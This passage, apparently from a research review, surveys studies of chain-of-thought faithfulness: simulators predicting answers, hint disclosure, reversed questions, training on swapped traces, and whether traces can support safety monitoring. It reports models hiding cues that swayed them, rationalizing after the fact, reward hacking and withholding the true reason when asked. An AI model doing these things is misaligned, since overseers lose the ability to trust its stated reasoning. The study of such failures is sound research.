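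A trace that shows what an answer depends on should help a reader predict the model's answer when the question changes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this idea for both measurement and training. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the trace and the answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a changed version of the question. The simulator also makes a prediction without the trace, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the trace helps.

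In one setting, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question doesn't. If the simulator can't predict correctly from the trace, the model rewrites the trace to state how the cue affected its answer, and a program keeps the rewrite if the simulator then predicts correctly. Training makes traces that help the simulator more likely and those that don't less likely. The model may still follow the cue, since the method rewards traces only for revealing whether it did.

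On logical entailment problems, the simulator initially detected 12 percent of the cases in which a cue had changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer. After training, it detected 87 percent, with a false alarm rate below 3 percent. The low false alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise learn to report that a cue changed the answer in every trace.

Training helped much less with cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts tested these cues on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored the simulator by the geometric mean of the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers it identified correctly. The score rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues that favored an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one.

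In the other setting, a language model changed the questions in more general ways, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking the same question about something else. Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not always because of the traces. On two of the four question sets, the simulator's predictions improved even without seeing the trace. On the other two, the trace's contribution grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. Learning to disclose a familiar kind of cue is evidently much easier than learning to write traces that let a reader predict answers to new questions.

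Repeated samples are necessary here too. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60 percent of the time, no prediction can be right more often than that. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure how much of the possible improvement a trace provides:

gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

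Suppose predictions are 70 percent accurate without the trace and 80 percent accurate with it. The gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33 percent. If the model's inconsistency limits accuracy to 90 percent, the gain can't exceed 67 percent. The three starting models had gains of 30 to 38 percent and limits of 64 to 73 percent.

The researchers then trained the models in various ways to write shorter traces. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases, and in those cases more than half of the loss usually came from less consistent answers. One model's most common answers on diabetes records made up 99.4 percent of its responses before this training and 83.5 percent after it. The gain on those records fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. Without repeated samples, the researchers might have attributed the whole drop to missing information in the traces.

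They also found that, for traces written before this training, reading the original trace made predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate when the changed input led the model to a different answer. The overall gain therefore came from cases in which the answer stayed the same, which reveal less about what the answer depends on.

### Does a trace have to mention the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. Any short explanation omits most of what produced an answer, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. They support this with three kinds of evidence.

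First, the researchers replaced traces that didn't mention the hint with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings and in up to 60 percent in one, so the answer often depended on the trace. However, a trace can affect the answer without showing why the model favored it.

Second, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90 percent at k = 16 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but stayed below 50 percent for the two Llama models. It hardly rose with the other hints. They argue that the rise points to incomplete explanations rather than to traces that are only occasionally faithful. But the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as k grows. If each trace independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning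 the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 89 percent. A monitor usually reads the one trace that led to an action, so the rate for single traces matters more.

Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that tight length limits explain many omissions, but other results weigh against this. When Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-120B on rewritten traces, it disclosed cues far more often, even though its average trace shrank from 137 words to 133. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models trained to write shorter traces mostly kept acknowledging cues about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. Mentioning a cue takes few words, and whether a model does so seems to depend more on its training than on the space available.

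The third kind of evidence bears most directly on input dependence. Zaman and Srivastava took a trace written with the hint, which didn't mention it, and placed it after the question without the hint. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | plain question, trace written with hint) − p(hinted answer | plain question, original trace)

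With the professor hint, the effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The hint changed the traces without being mentioned in them, and the changed traces affected the answers. Searching the traces for a mention of the hint would miss this dependence, but comparing traces sampled with and without the hint could reveal it.

The indirect effect doesn't show whether the traces are faithful. A model could produce the same effect by choosing option B because of the hint and then writing an argument for B, since such an argument makes B more probable even without the hint. A person reading that argument would not learn why the model chose B. Zaman and Srivastava accept hint mention as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and the evidence supports that use. But hint mention is too narrow to measure faithfulness as a whole,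 and it can greatly understate input dependence.

Their own labels are also unreliable. Compared with human labels, their judge was right in only 36 percent of the cases where it reported a mention, and it found only 31 percent of the real mentions. The ellipsis test results held when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's wording.

### Reversed questions

Hints are artificial, and a model may treat them differently from an ordinary question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) uses questions with nothing added to the prompt. It asks a model whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. The facts in the trace should be the same for both questions, and the yes-or-no answer should reverse.

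In one example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Reversing the question clearly changed the trace, but the model should have used the same hemisphere comparison both times, and it often failed to change its answer to yes.

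The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other subjects, and sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models and a pretrained baseline. They flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer.
- Across all questions of that type, the model favored yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
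- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that preference.

The share of flagged pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget, had two flagged pairs, or 0.04 percent. These models are now old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

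Chance could produce some of the flags. A model that guessed at random would give at least 15 of 20 answers in a given direction on about 2 percent of pairs. To check, the researchers sampled 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76 percent of the flagged pairs still qualified. They also estimate that about 2 percent of their questions remain ambiguous after filtering. Ambiguity could therefore explain the lowest rates, but not a rate of 13 percent.

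The reason the answers fail to reverse is less clear. The researchers think models often lean toward yes or no before they start reasoning and then write an argument to fit. They could partly predict this leaning from the model's internal state before the trace began, which supports their view. Alternatively, the order of the question may affect which facts the model recalls. In the median model with enough flagged pairs to analyze, 52 percent of these pairs kept the same argument but had inconsistent facts, such as different release dates for the same film. Differences in recall might explain many of these. In another 18 percent, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which recall cannot explain.

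### Asking about another quantity

In a reversed question, one wrong trace can look as plausible as the other. Researchers can measure the response more exactly if they know which steps each question requires. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a program that generates word problems with a full record of which quantities depend on which. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on these problems, each paired with a trace that computed only the quantities the question required. They trained other models on traces swapped between unrelated problems.

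In one problem, the text gives the number of ilea, a part of the intestine, in each manatee. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The solution goes from ilea to manatees to salivary glands, then to organs per manatee and organs per marsh. If the researchers keep the text but ask how many salivary glands a manatee has, the last two steps are unnecessary.

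Earlier research took the absence of unneeded steps as a sign that such models plan which quantities to compute. But every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain, so a model could appear to plan by always working toward the end, whatever the question was. Asking about another quantity distinguishes the two explanations.

The table shows results for problems that originally required 20 operations. The wider problems contain more sentences that the original question doesn't need.

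| Problems | Question | Unneeded sentences | Accuracy | Correct answers with unneeded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 1 | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Standard | Re-asked | 2–9 | 86.9% | 3.7% |
| Wider | Original | 6 | 67.6% | 1.3% |
| Wider | Re-asked | 6–15 | 76.3% | 9.6% |

Re-asking leaves more unneeded sentences that the model could use, but this alone doesn't explain the increase. When the wider problems kept their original question, they had six unneeded sentences, and the model still added steps in only 1.3 percent of its correct answers.

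Between 89 and 97 percent of the unneeded quantities in the steps the model added belonged to the chain for the original question, although such quantities made up only 18 to 28 percent of those available. The model had never seen the original question for these problems. It apparently recognized from the text which quantity a training question would have asked for, and sometimes kept working toward it.

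The effect is small in absolute terms. More than 90 percent of the correct answers to re-asked questions had traces with no unneeded steps, so the traces mostly responded to the new question. The model is also tiny and was trained on only one kind of question, so the percentages don't carry over to large models. But the experiment detects a fault that checks of answers and individual steps would miss. Accuracy was slightly higher on the re-asked questions, perhaps because many of them needed fewer steps. In one published example, the model answered correctly and the checking program accepted every step of its trace, although four of the steps were needed only for the original question.

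## Training models on reasoning that belongs to other problems

On re-asked word problems, a model sometimes wrote steps for a question it hadn't been asked. Researchers can also train a model to do this every time, by pairing each training problem with its own correct answer but the trace of a different problem. The model learns to read a problem, write a trace for another one, and then answer the first. Testing answers and traces separately shows how accurate the answers remain when the trace is unrelated to the input.

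Because problems and traces are paired at random, the problem doesn't help predict the trace. A model that learned this perfectly would draw its traces from the same distribution for every problem. Such a model would show template collapse by design, so any skill in its answers would have to come directly from the problem rather than through the trace.

### Mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found and a closed list of cells it has explored. It scores each open cell by adding the number of moves from the start (g) to an estimate of the moves still needed (h), here the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It then moves the cell with the lowest score to the closed list, adds that cell's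 free neighbors to the open list, and repeats.

Suppose the start is cell (1,1), the goal is (3,1), and the only route runs through (2,1). After closing the start, the algorithm would write "create 2 1 c1 c1" and "close 2 1 c1 c1", then the same two operations for the goal. The last two numbers in each operation are g and h. The researchers' checker replays these operations on the maze. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never reaches the goal. If (2,1) is a wall in the current maze, the trace is invalid, even if it would be valid for another maze. A separate test checks whether the final path works.

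The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on correct traces, on swapped traces, or on solutions without traces. A revised version of the study (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2026) also includes a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model found a working path in new mazes of the type it had trained on.

| Model | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
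|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 2025 version | 4.0% | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| From scratch, revised version | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Pretrained Qwen3, 8 billion | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces. The first error in most of them was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list or entering a wall. Yet among the models trained from scratch, those trained on swapped traces did slightly better than those trained on correct traces. The advantage was larger for models trained on a different type of maze, with loops and scattered walls. Those models reached 89.1 percent accuracy with swapped traces and 56.2 percent with correct traces, and a second pair of training runs reached 86.8 and 64.9 percent.

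Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes gave an answer that didn't match its trace. In about 8 percent of its responses, the trace followed the rules of A*, but the path the model gave didn't match the search.

### Did the irrelevant traces help?

Among the models trained from scratch, the one without traces solved only 10.0 percent of the mazes, so the swapped traces seem to have helped a great deal. They may have helped in two ways that don't require a trace to match its maze. Swapped traces are full of neighboring cells and distances, so training on them may teach a model how grids work. Writing a long trace also gives the model more computation before it answers. The model without traces lacked both that training and the extra computation. A fairer baseline would be a model that writes equally long filler before each answer, and another would be a model trained on swapped traces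 but tested without them.

Filler, meaning repeated meaningless tokens, can help models on some tasks. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which models wrote filler instead of reasoning and lost little accuracy on a synthetic problem whose steps can run in parallel. Filler did not seem to replace reasoning whose steps depend on one another.

The pretrained model reached 98.0 percent accuracy without a single valid trace, and 99.7 percent when it trained on solutions alone. The revised paper emphasizes the gain over the base model, which solved 1.3 percent before any training on mazes. That gain shows that the training worked, but not that the traces contributed to it. The researchers add that Qwen may have encountered maze problems before and only needed to learn the answer format.

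Swapped traces gave the pretrained model no clear advantage on unfamiliar mazes either. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3 percent when trained on correct traces, 78.2 percent with solutions alone and 76.6 percent with swapped traces. On cave-like mazes, it did best with no traces (61.5 percent) and worst with swapped ones (38.1 percent). The large benefit of swapped traces appeared only in the models trained from scratch.

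### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Accuracy dipped when the training set mixed swapped and unswapped traces. Models trained on 50,000 mazes solved 64.7 percent of familiar mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 percent with half swapped and 60.0 percent with three quarters swapped. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean.

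The dip might also occur because a model trained on a mixture has to learn two tasks, one in which the trace leads to the answer and one in which the model has to ignore the trace. It gets fewer examples of each task and has to identify which kind of trace it has just written. These difficulties could lower accuracy even if a correct trace is useful.

The researchers then trained the mixed models further with GRPO, rewarding only working paths. Accuracy rose in all three models, but the traces didn't improve consistently.

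| Traces swapped in training | Accuracy before and after | Correct paths with a valid trace, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

The model that improved most also wrote the fewest valid traces. Outcome rewards can therefore make a model better at its task while making its traces less related to the problem. A model that needed its trace to succeed would not show this pattern, but these models had already learned to find paths without relying on one.

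### Word problems

Puduppully and colleagues applied the same method to their generated word problems, such as the one about manatees and salt marshes. They trained their small models on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on new problems of the same difficulty and on harder ones with 20 to 23 operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 × 16 = 14.

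Their checker tests whether each step uses the quantities the problem specifies, whether the trace has already defined them, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. In the manatee problem, the number of organs per manatee is the number of salivary glands plus the number of ilea. A trace that adds the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of glands fails, even though both numbers are 21. But the checker doesn't test how a step combines its quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

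The table shows accuracy by type of training trace. In the shuffled traces, some or all of the text was in random order.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
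| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Fully shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 81.7 percent of the familiar problems correctly but never wrote a valid trace. One problem asked about the bones of a shark and another about the animals in a newt nook. For both, the model wrote the same three steps about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, changing only the letters that stood for the quantities. It then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7.

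Most of this accuracy came from short problems. Nearly half of the test problems needed four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those. Its accuracy fell to 37 percent at ten operations, 20 percent at fifteen, and 16 to 18 percent on harder problems. On those harder problems, it did little better than a model that always answered zero, which would score about 15 percent because multiplying by zero anywhere in a chain often makes the final answer zero.

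The model trained on swapped traces scored 81.7 percent, while the model trained without traces scored 87.6 percent, so the irrelevant traces did not help and probably did some harm. On problems with ten operations, the model trained without traces scored 58 percent and the one trained on swapped traces scored 37 percent. A second training run with swapped traces scored 79.9 percent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. Giving each problem a trace from another problem with the same number of operations barely changed the score (81.4 percent), even though the length of such a trace reveals something about the problem.

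In the maze study, by contrast, models trained on swapped traces often still did well on unfamiliar mazes. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because those mazes changed the layout within a fixed grid, while their own harder word problems required a longer chain of dependent calculations. A model can do only a limited number of these calculations without writing something down. This would explain why correct traces raised accuracy from 18 to 83 percent on problems with 20 operations but made no difference on problems with four.

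### Shuffled traces

In the shuffling experiment, the researchers randomly reordered the tokens in the first part of each training trace and left the remaining sentences intact. The models learned to write a jumble followed by readable steps, so no trace passed the checker. But with 10 percent of the sentences shuffled, the models reached 99.9 percent accuracy on familiar problems and did about as well on harder ones as models trained on correct traces.

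An unreadable block can still carry information about the input, because it contains the names and numbers of its own problem. Cross-scoring would probably match it to the right prompt easily. In one published example, the first readable step used 13 as the value of B, and a later step used 22 as the value of K. Both values were correct, although the unreadable block before them never stated which number belonged to which letter. In another example, the model used the wrong value for a quantity from the block, and the error carried through to its answer.

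However, the 99.9 percent score doesn't show that the shuffled text helped. Because the researchers shuffled whole sentences, "10 percent" amounted to about 21 percent of the tokens, which left 79 percent readable. The missing part was usually a step or two, and the model trained without traces could solve problems of up to four operations. The fully shuffled traces are a better test of shuffled text alone. The model trained on them scored 66.6 percent, well below the 87.6 percent for no trace, so the information these traces contained about the input was not enough to make them useful.

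Swapped and lightly shuffled traces both score zero for validity, even though a swapped trace is unrelated to the problem and a lightly shuffled one is still mostly a derivation for it. An invalid trace may therefore depend on its input completely, partly or not at all, but a valid trace almost has to depend on it, because it must name and calculate that problem's quantities.

Small errors can also make a trace invalid. The model trained only on correct traces wrote an invalid trace for 0.5 percent of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6 percent on problems with 23. More than half of the invalid traces on the 23-operation problems passed every grammar and arithmetic check, so their errors could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

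This rate may be unusually high because every number in these problems lies between 0 and 22 and many are zero, so errors often cancel out. They would be less likely to do so in ordinary mathematics. Of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 had a trace that the checker couldn't parse. In another 234, the model used the wrong quantity but got the right value, and in 119 it got a wrong value but later multiplied it by zero.

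### Should anyone read traces as reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group at Arizona State University contributed to both studies, argue that researchers should stop treating traces as reasoning or thinking. They call the habit wishful, poorly supported by evidence, and likely to create false confidence and misdirect research. They accept that writing a trace improves accuracy and that some traces may make sense to a reader. But they object to relying on that meaning, because a model could have copied the style of human reasoning from its training data without performing the steps it describes. They exclude tool calls, which the receiving software must be able to interpret.

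Kambhampati and colleagues cite *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), in which traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the best training material for three of four models, but people rated them the least interpretable of the types compared. They also cite an experiment in which showing people a trace made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. They recommend checking the solution itself and advise against depending on traces to monitor AI systems where safety is critical.

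This advice is sound when someone can check the solution, and the experiments show that a correct answer is weak evidence of a valid trace. They are much weaker evidence about what traces mean in models trained normally, because the researchers taught these models to write irrelevant traces. The results show that a model can be accurate on some tasks without a relevant trace, but not that a model trained on relevant traces, or rewarded for solving hard problems, writes irrelevant ones.

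The word problems also provide evidence against the broader position. At 20 operations, the model trained on correct traces was five times as accurate as the one trained on swapped traces, and 92.5 percent of its correct answers came with a valid derivation. The content of the traces mattered most on problems that were too long to solve internally. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a trace can be necessary and still be wrong, so someone monitoring it may read an incorrect derivation.

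Other experiments suggest that content matters in larger models too. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared, in 25 models, long and short traces that contained the same reasoning. Extra length made almost no difference for most reasoning models, and where it did help, the gain came from text that checked the work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any extra tokens help. But content matters more in some parts of a trace than in others. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing one class of steps with text from another trace did not reduce accuracy, while the same replacement elsewhere reduced it by about 2 points.

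Kambhampati and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of their own, which is that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can understand it. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares it to mumbling words to jog one's memory. They write the addition as a function of the task and the model:

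PA = f(T, LLM)

Here T is the task and PA is the prompt augmentation. If useful additions differ between tasks, this theory predicts that traces will depend on their input, even when they are unreadable. Swapped traces cannot be tailored to the task, so the maze results support at most a weaker version of it, in which one general kind of addition helps with every maze. Cross-scoring could test the theory on ordinary models, even if their traces are unreadable.

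The largest uncertainty is whether any of this applies to the newest systems. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their small synthetic models, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also accepted that failures in small open models may not occur in the best commercial ones. Puduppully and colleagues also did not measure whether a trace faithfully records the computation behind an answer, so an invalid trace may accompany useful reasoning inside the model.

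Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with Kambhampati and told the magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He cites the published reasoning behind the model's May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The solution is strong evidence of what the model can do, but readers can't tell from the published text what the model's traces mean, because the text is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw traces of their reasoning models private.

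## Degeneration, reward hacking, unfaithful explanation or ordinary routine

Models trained on swapped traces write irrelevant reasoning because researchers taught them to. When any other model starts to write much the same reasoning for every input, at least four explanations fit its low mutual information score. They make different predictions about reward, success and the effect of changing the trace.

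### Four readings and their predictions

The first explanation is degeneration, in which the model loses an earlier ability to fit its reasoning to the input. Noisy updates damage that ability, and training doesn't repair it because the reward doesn't evaluate the trace. Success and reward should then both fall below those of an earlier checkpoint, since the change brings no benefit. The model's answers should also fit their inputs less well, but it may still be able to use a good trace if given one.

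In reward hacking, training successfully optimizes the wrong objective. Text that suits any question earns reward more reliably than an honest attempt to answer, so measured reward should be high while true success is low. The answer only has to reflect the input features that the scorer checks. Whether the answer also depends on the reasoning trace varies with the exploit.

An unfaithful explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The model works out the answer internally, without relying on the trace, so reward and success can both stay high while the trace becomes generic. In this case, the answer should change correctly when the input changes but stay the same when someone alters the trace.

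The last possibility is ordinary routine. Someone adding columns of figures could write "add the units, carry, add the tens" for every sum. The words record the procedure, and the figures are already on the page. Reward and success should be high here too, but the trace helps produce the answer. Replacing it with the wrong procedure should lower performance, while swapping it for the trace from another sum should make no difference.

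| Reading | Measured reward | True success | Answer's dependence on the input | Answer's dependence on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degeneration | Falls or stays low | Falls | Weakens | May remain, so a bad trace can lead to a bad answer |
| Reward hacking | High or rising | Low or falling | Weak, except for features the scorer checks | Varies with the exploit |
| Unfaithful explanation | High | High | Strong and direct | Weak |
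| Ordinary routine | High | High | Strong and direct | Strong for the procedure, weak for which input the trace came from |

"Direct" follows from the data processing inequality: if the trace hardly varies, correct answers to varied questions must draw on the prompt itself.

Reward and success are enough to identify clear cases of degeneration and reward hacking. They cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an ordinary routine, because in both cases the model succeeds and its traces are uniform.

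The table works better on a whole training run than on one checkpoint. In *RAGEN-2*, retrieval accuracy fell before success did. Someone who examined the agent in between would have seen good results and increasingly generic reasoning, and might have concluded that the task was routine. The readings can also overlap, since a model may write a standard procedure for a routine task and then not use it.

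### Changing the trace

Wang and colleagues call the question of faithfulness "related but not equivalent" to their own. They use faithfulness to mean that the reasoning causally supports a decision. They study whether the reasoning becomes less sensitive to the input, which can happen even when each explanation remains self-consistent. They therefore measure how the trace depends on the input, but don't test whether editing the trace, cutting it short or inserting text changes the answer. That test would separate unfaithful explanation from ordinary routine.

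The success rates below are invented to show what such a test could reveal about an agent that writes nearly the same trace for every Sokoban board. They leave out reward hacking because comparing reward with success already identifies it.

| Trace supplied to the agent | Degeneration | Unfaithful explanation | Ordinary routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Its trace for another board | 20% | 80% | 80% |
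| Meaningless filler of equal length | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| A correct plan for this board | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Swapping traces between boards has no effect in any column, because the traces were already interchangeable. Replacing the trace with filler distinguishes routine from unfaithful explanation. Filler is a better control than an empty trace, which would also remove the computation the model performs while writing. Supplying a correct plan tests whether a degenerated agent can still follow good reasoning.

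### Altered steps and model size

After an edit, the answer may follow the edit, stay as it was, or become something else, and a single rate can't distinguish all three. In Xin's box-swap task, the smallest Qwen3 base model followed the altered arrangement 16 percent of the time, returned to the correct sequence 4 percent of the time, and produced some other wrong sequence 77 percent of the time. Its low rate of following edits mostly reflects an inability to track the boxes, so it is little evidence that the model computed the answer elsewhere.

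Skill accounts for most of the differences in how often models follow edits. Across the 25 open models that Xin tested, the rate of following edits was almost perfectly correlated with the share of unedited traces that were correct up to the same point (r = 0.99). A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion were about equally skilled and followed edits equally often. Post-training made little difference of its own. From 4 billion parameters upward, the base and post-trained Qwen3 models differed by less than 3 percentage points on problems where their own earlier steps were correct.

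This seems to conflict with a 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models often depend less on their traces. Xin explains the difference by task difficulty, which seems right. Post-trained Qwen3 models solved 9 percent of two-swap problems without written steps at 0.6 billion parameters and 58 percent at 14 billion, and a model that can solve a problem internally needs its trace less. On longer problems, the capable models performed at chance without written steps, so the larger models' extra skill there was in using the trace.

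The type of edit also matters. Xin cites evidence that larger models recover better from errors inserted into mathematical reasoning. An arithmetic slip usually contradicts numbers still in the question, so a capable model can recompute them. A wrong but possible arrangement of boxes doesn't contradict any nearby text, so the model would have to redo every swap to recover. A study that inserted only arithmetic slips could therefore make a model appear to ignore its trace when it had read and corrected it.

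Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models ran with their long-form thinking mode switched off. Larger reasoning models may be able to do much more internally, so the upward trend may not continue.

### Inserted reasons

An experimenter can also add a reason that the model would never have written. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared. They began the model's thinking section with an instruction to leave that item out. The "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while the "plausible" version gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

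Three models answered each request 100 times with no hint, 100 with the extreme hint and 100 with the plausible one, for 45,000 responses in total. The researchers then asked in a follow-up question why the item was missing. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Disclosed, extreme hint | Disclosed, plausible hint |
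|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The request was identical in all conditions, so the inserted text must have caused the change. This shows that these models' answers can depend on their traces. It is weaker evidence about the traces they normally write, because "NO Einstein" is a command, and a model may obey a command in its thinking section while making little use of its ordinary reasoning there. Also, nothing in the list-making request contradicts the inserted text.

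The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. The researchers report follow-up answers for all 30,000 responses with a hint, which would include lists that still contained the item. For those lists, the follow-up question wrongly assumed that the item was missing. If every disclosure came from a list that did omit the item, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible hints would be 63 percent instead of 35. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme hints only to 7 percent, so the model does rarely disclose those.

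In this experiment the trace contained the true reason, but the later explanation left it out. Asking a model why it gave an answer is a poor way to decide between the four readings, because the model may give another reason even when the trace determined the answer.

### Answers before the end of the trace

If a model reaches its answer early, cutting off the rest of the trace shouldn't change that answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let models write a complete trace, then forced an answer after each sentence of it. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed at all in only 32 percent of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

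Both averages combine tasks with very different results. The forced answer never changed in 98 percent of problems that required choosing a software tool, 59 percent of multiple-choice questions, 54 percent of problems that required writing a search query and only 19 percent of problems with a numeric answer. So the model had made its decision before it wrote most of the tool-selection traces.

The 760-token figure also depends on smoothing, which discards changes that last only a few sentences. Without smoothing, the average over the four tasks is about 550 tokens. Both figures appear to leave out traces in which the answer never changed. By this measure, all of the text in those traces came after the decision.

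A trace may have an effect even when the answer stays the same. On a four-option question, a model may favor option C with 40 percent probability before it starts reasoning and 99 percent when it finishes, and its forced answer would be C throughout. A guess can also match the final answer by luck. Early stopping is a more practical test. Datta and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to predict when the current answer would match the final one. Stopping on the probe's signal saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent. On numeric problems, saving 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy by about 4 percent.

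*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses the model's internal state without forcing an answer. At each step, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, to estimate the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this probability exceeded 30 percent, and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two indicators agreed at 61.9 percent of steps.

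Disagreement alone is not a fault, because a person who sees the solution early and states it at the end of a careful explanation would also produce many steps where the indicators differ. The researchers' further analysis is more informative. They classified 58.0 percent of the 168,302 detected mismatches as confabulated steps, in which the model kept writing while its internal probability for the answer hardly moved. The categories overlap, so a single step can be counted more than once.

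Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting the same trace at a random step. This suggests that the text from there on was often unnecessary. But a random cut may come earlier and leave the model with less reasoning, which could explain some of the gap. The replacement test, in which text from another trace did no harm at these steps, doesn't have that problem.

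Readers cannot easily spot such steps. Three language models given only the text agreed well with one another, but they labeled 82 percent of the cases as another kind of mismatch, in which the model settles on an answer before stating it. Writing a trace raised accuracy more on tasks where the two indicators agreed less (r = −0.42), although one planning benchmark accounts for much of this correlation. Early commitment therefore supports the unfaithful-explanation reading only for the text that comes after it, because the steps before it may have produced the answer.

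### Dependence between the steps of a trace

Editing the trace at every step takes a lot of compute, and each edit forces the model to continue from text it didn't write. A statistical alternative is to measure how much each step depends on the ones before it, and how much of that dependence the written argument explains. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) does this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much information two variables share once a third is known.

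Here the third thing is the question, q. Write A₁ to Aₙ for the steps and Y for the answer. The total dependence is

D = Σ I(Aᵢ; earlier steps | q) + I(Y; all steps | q)

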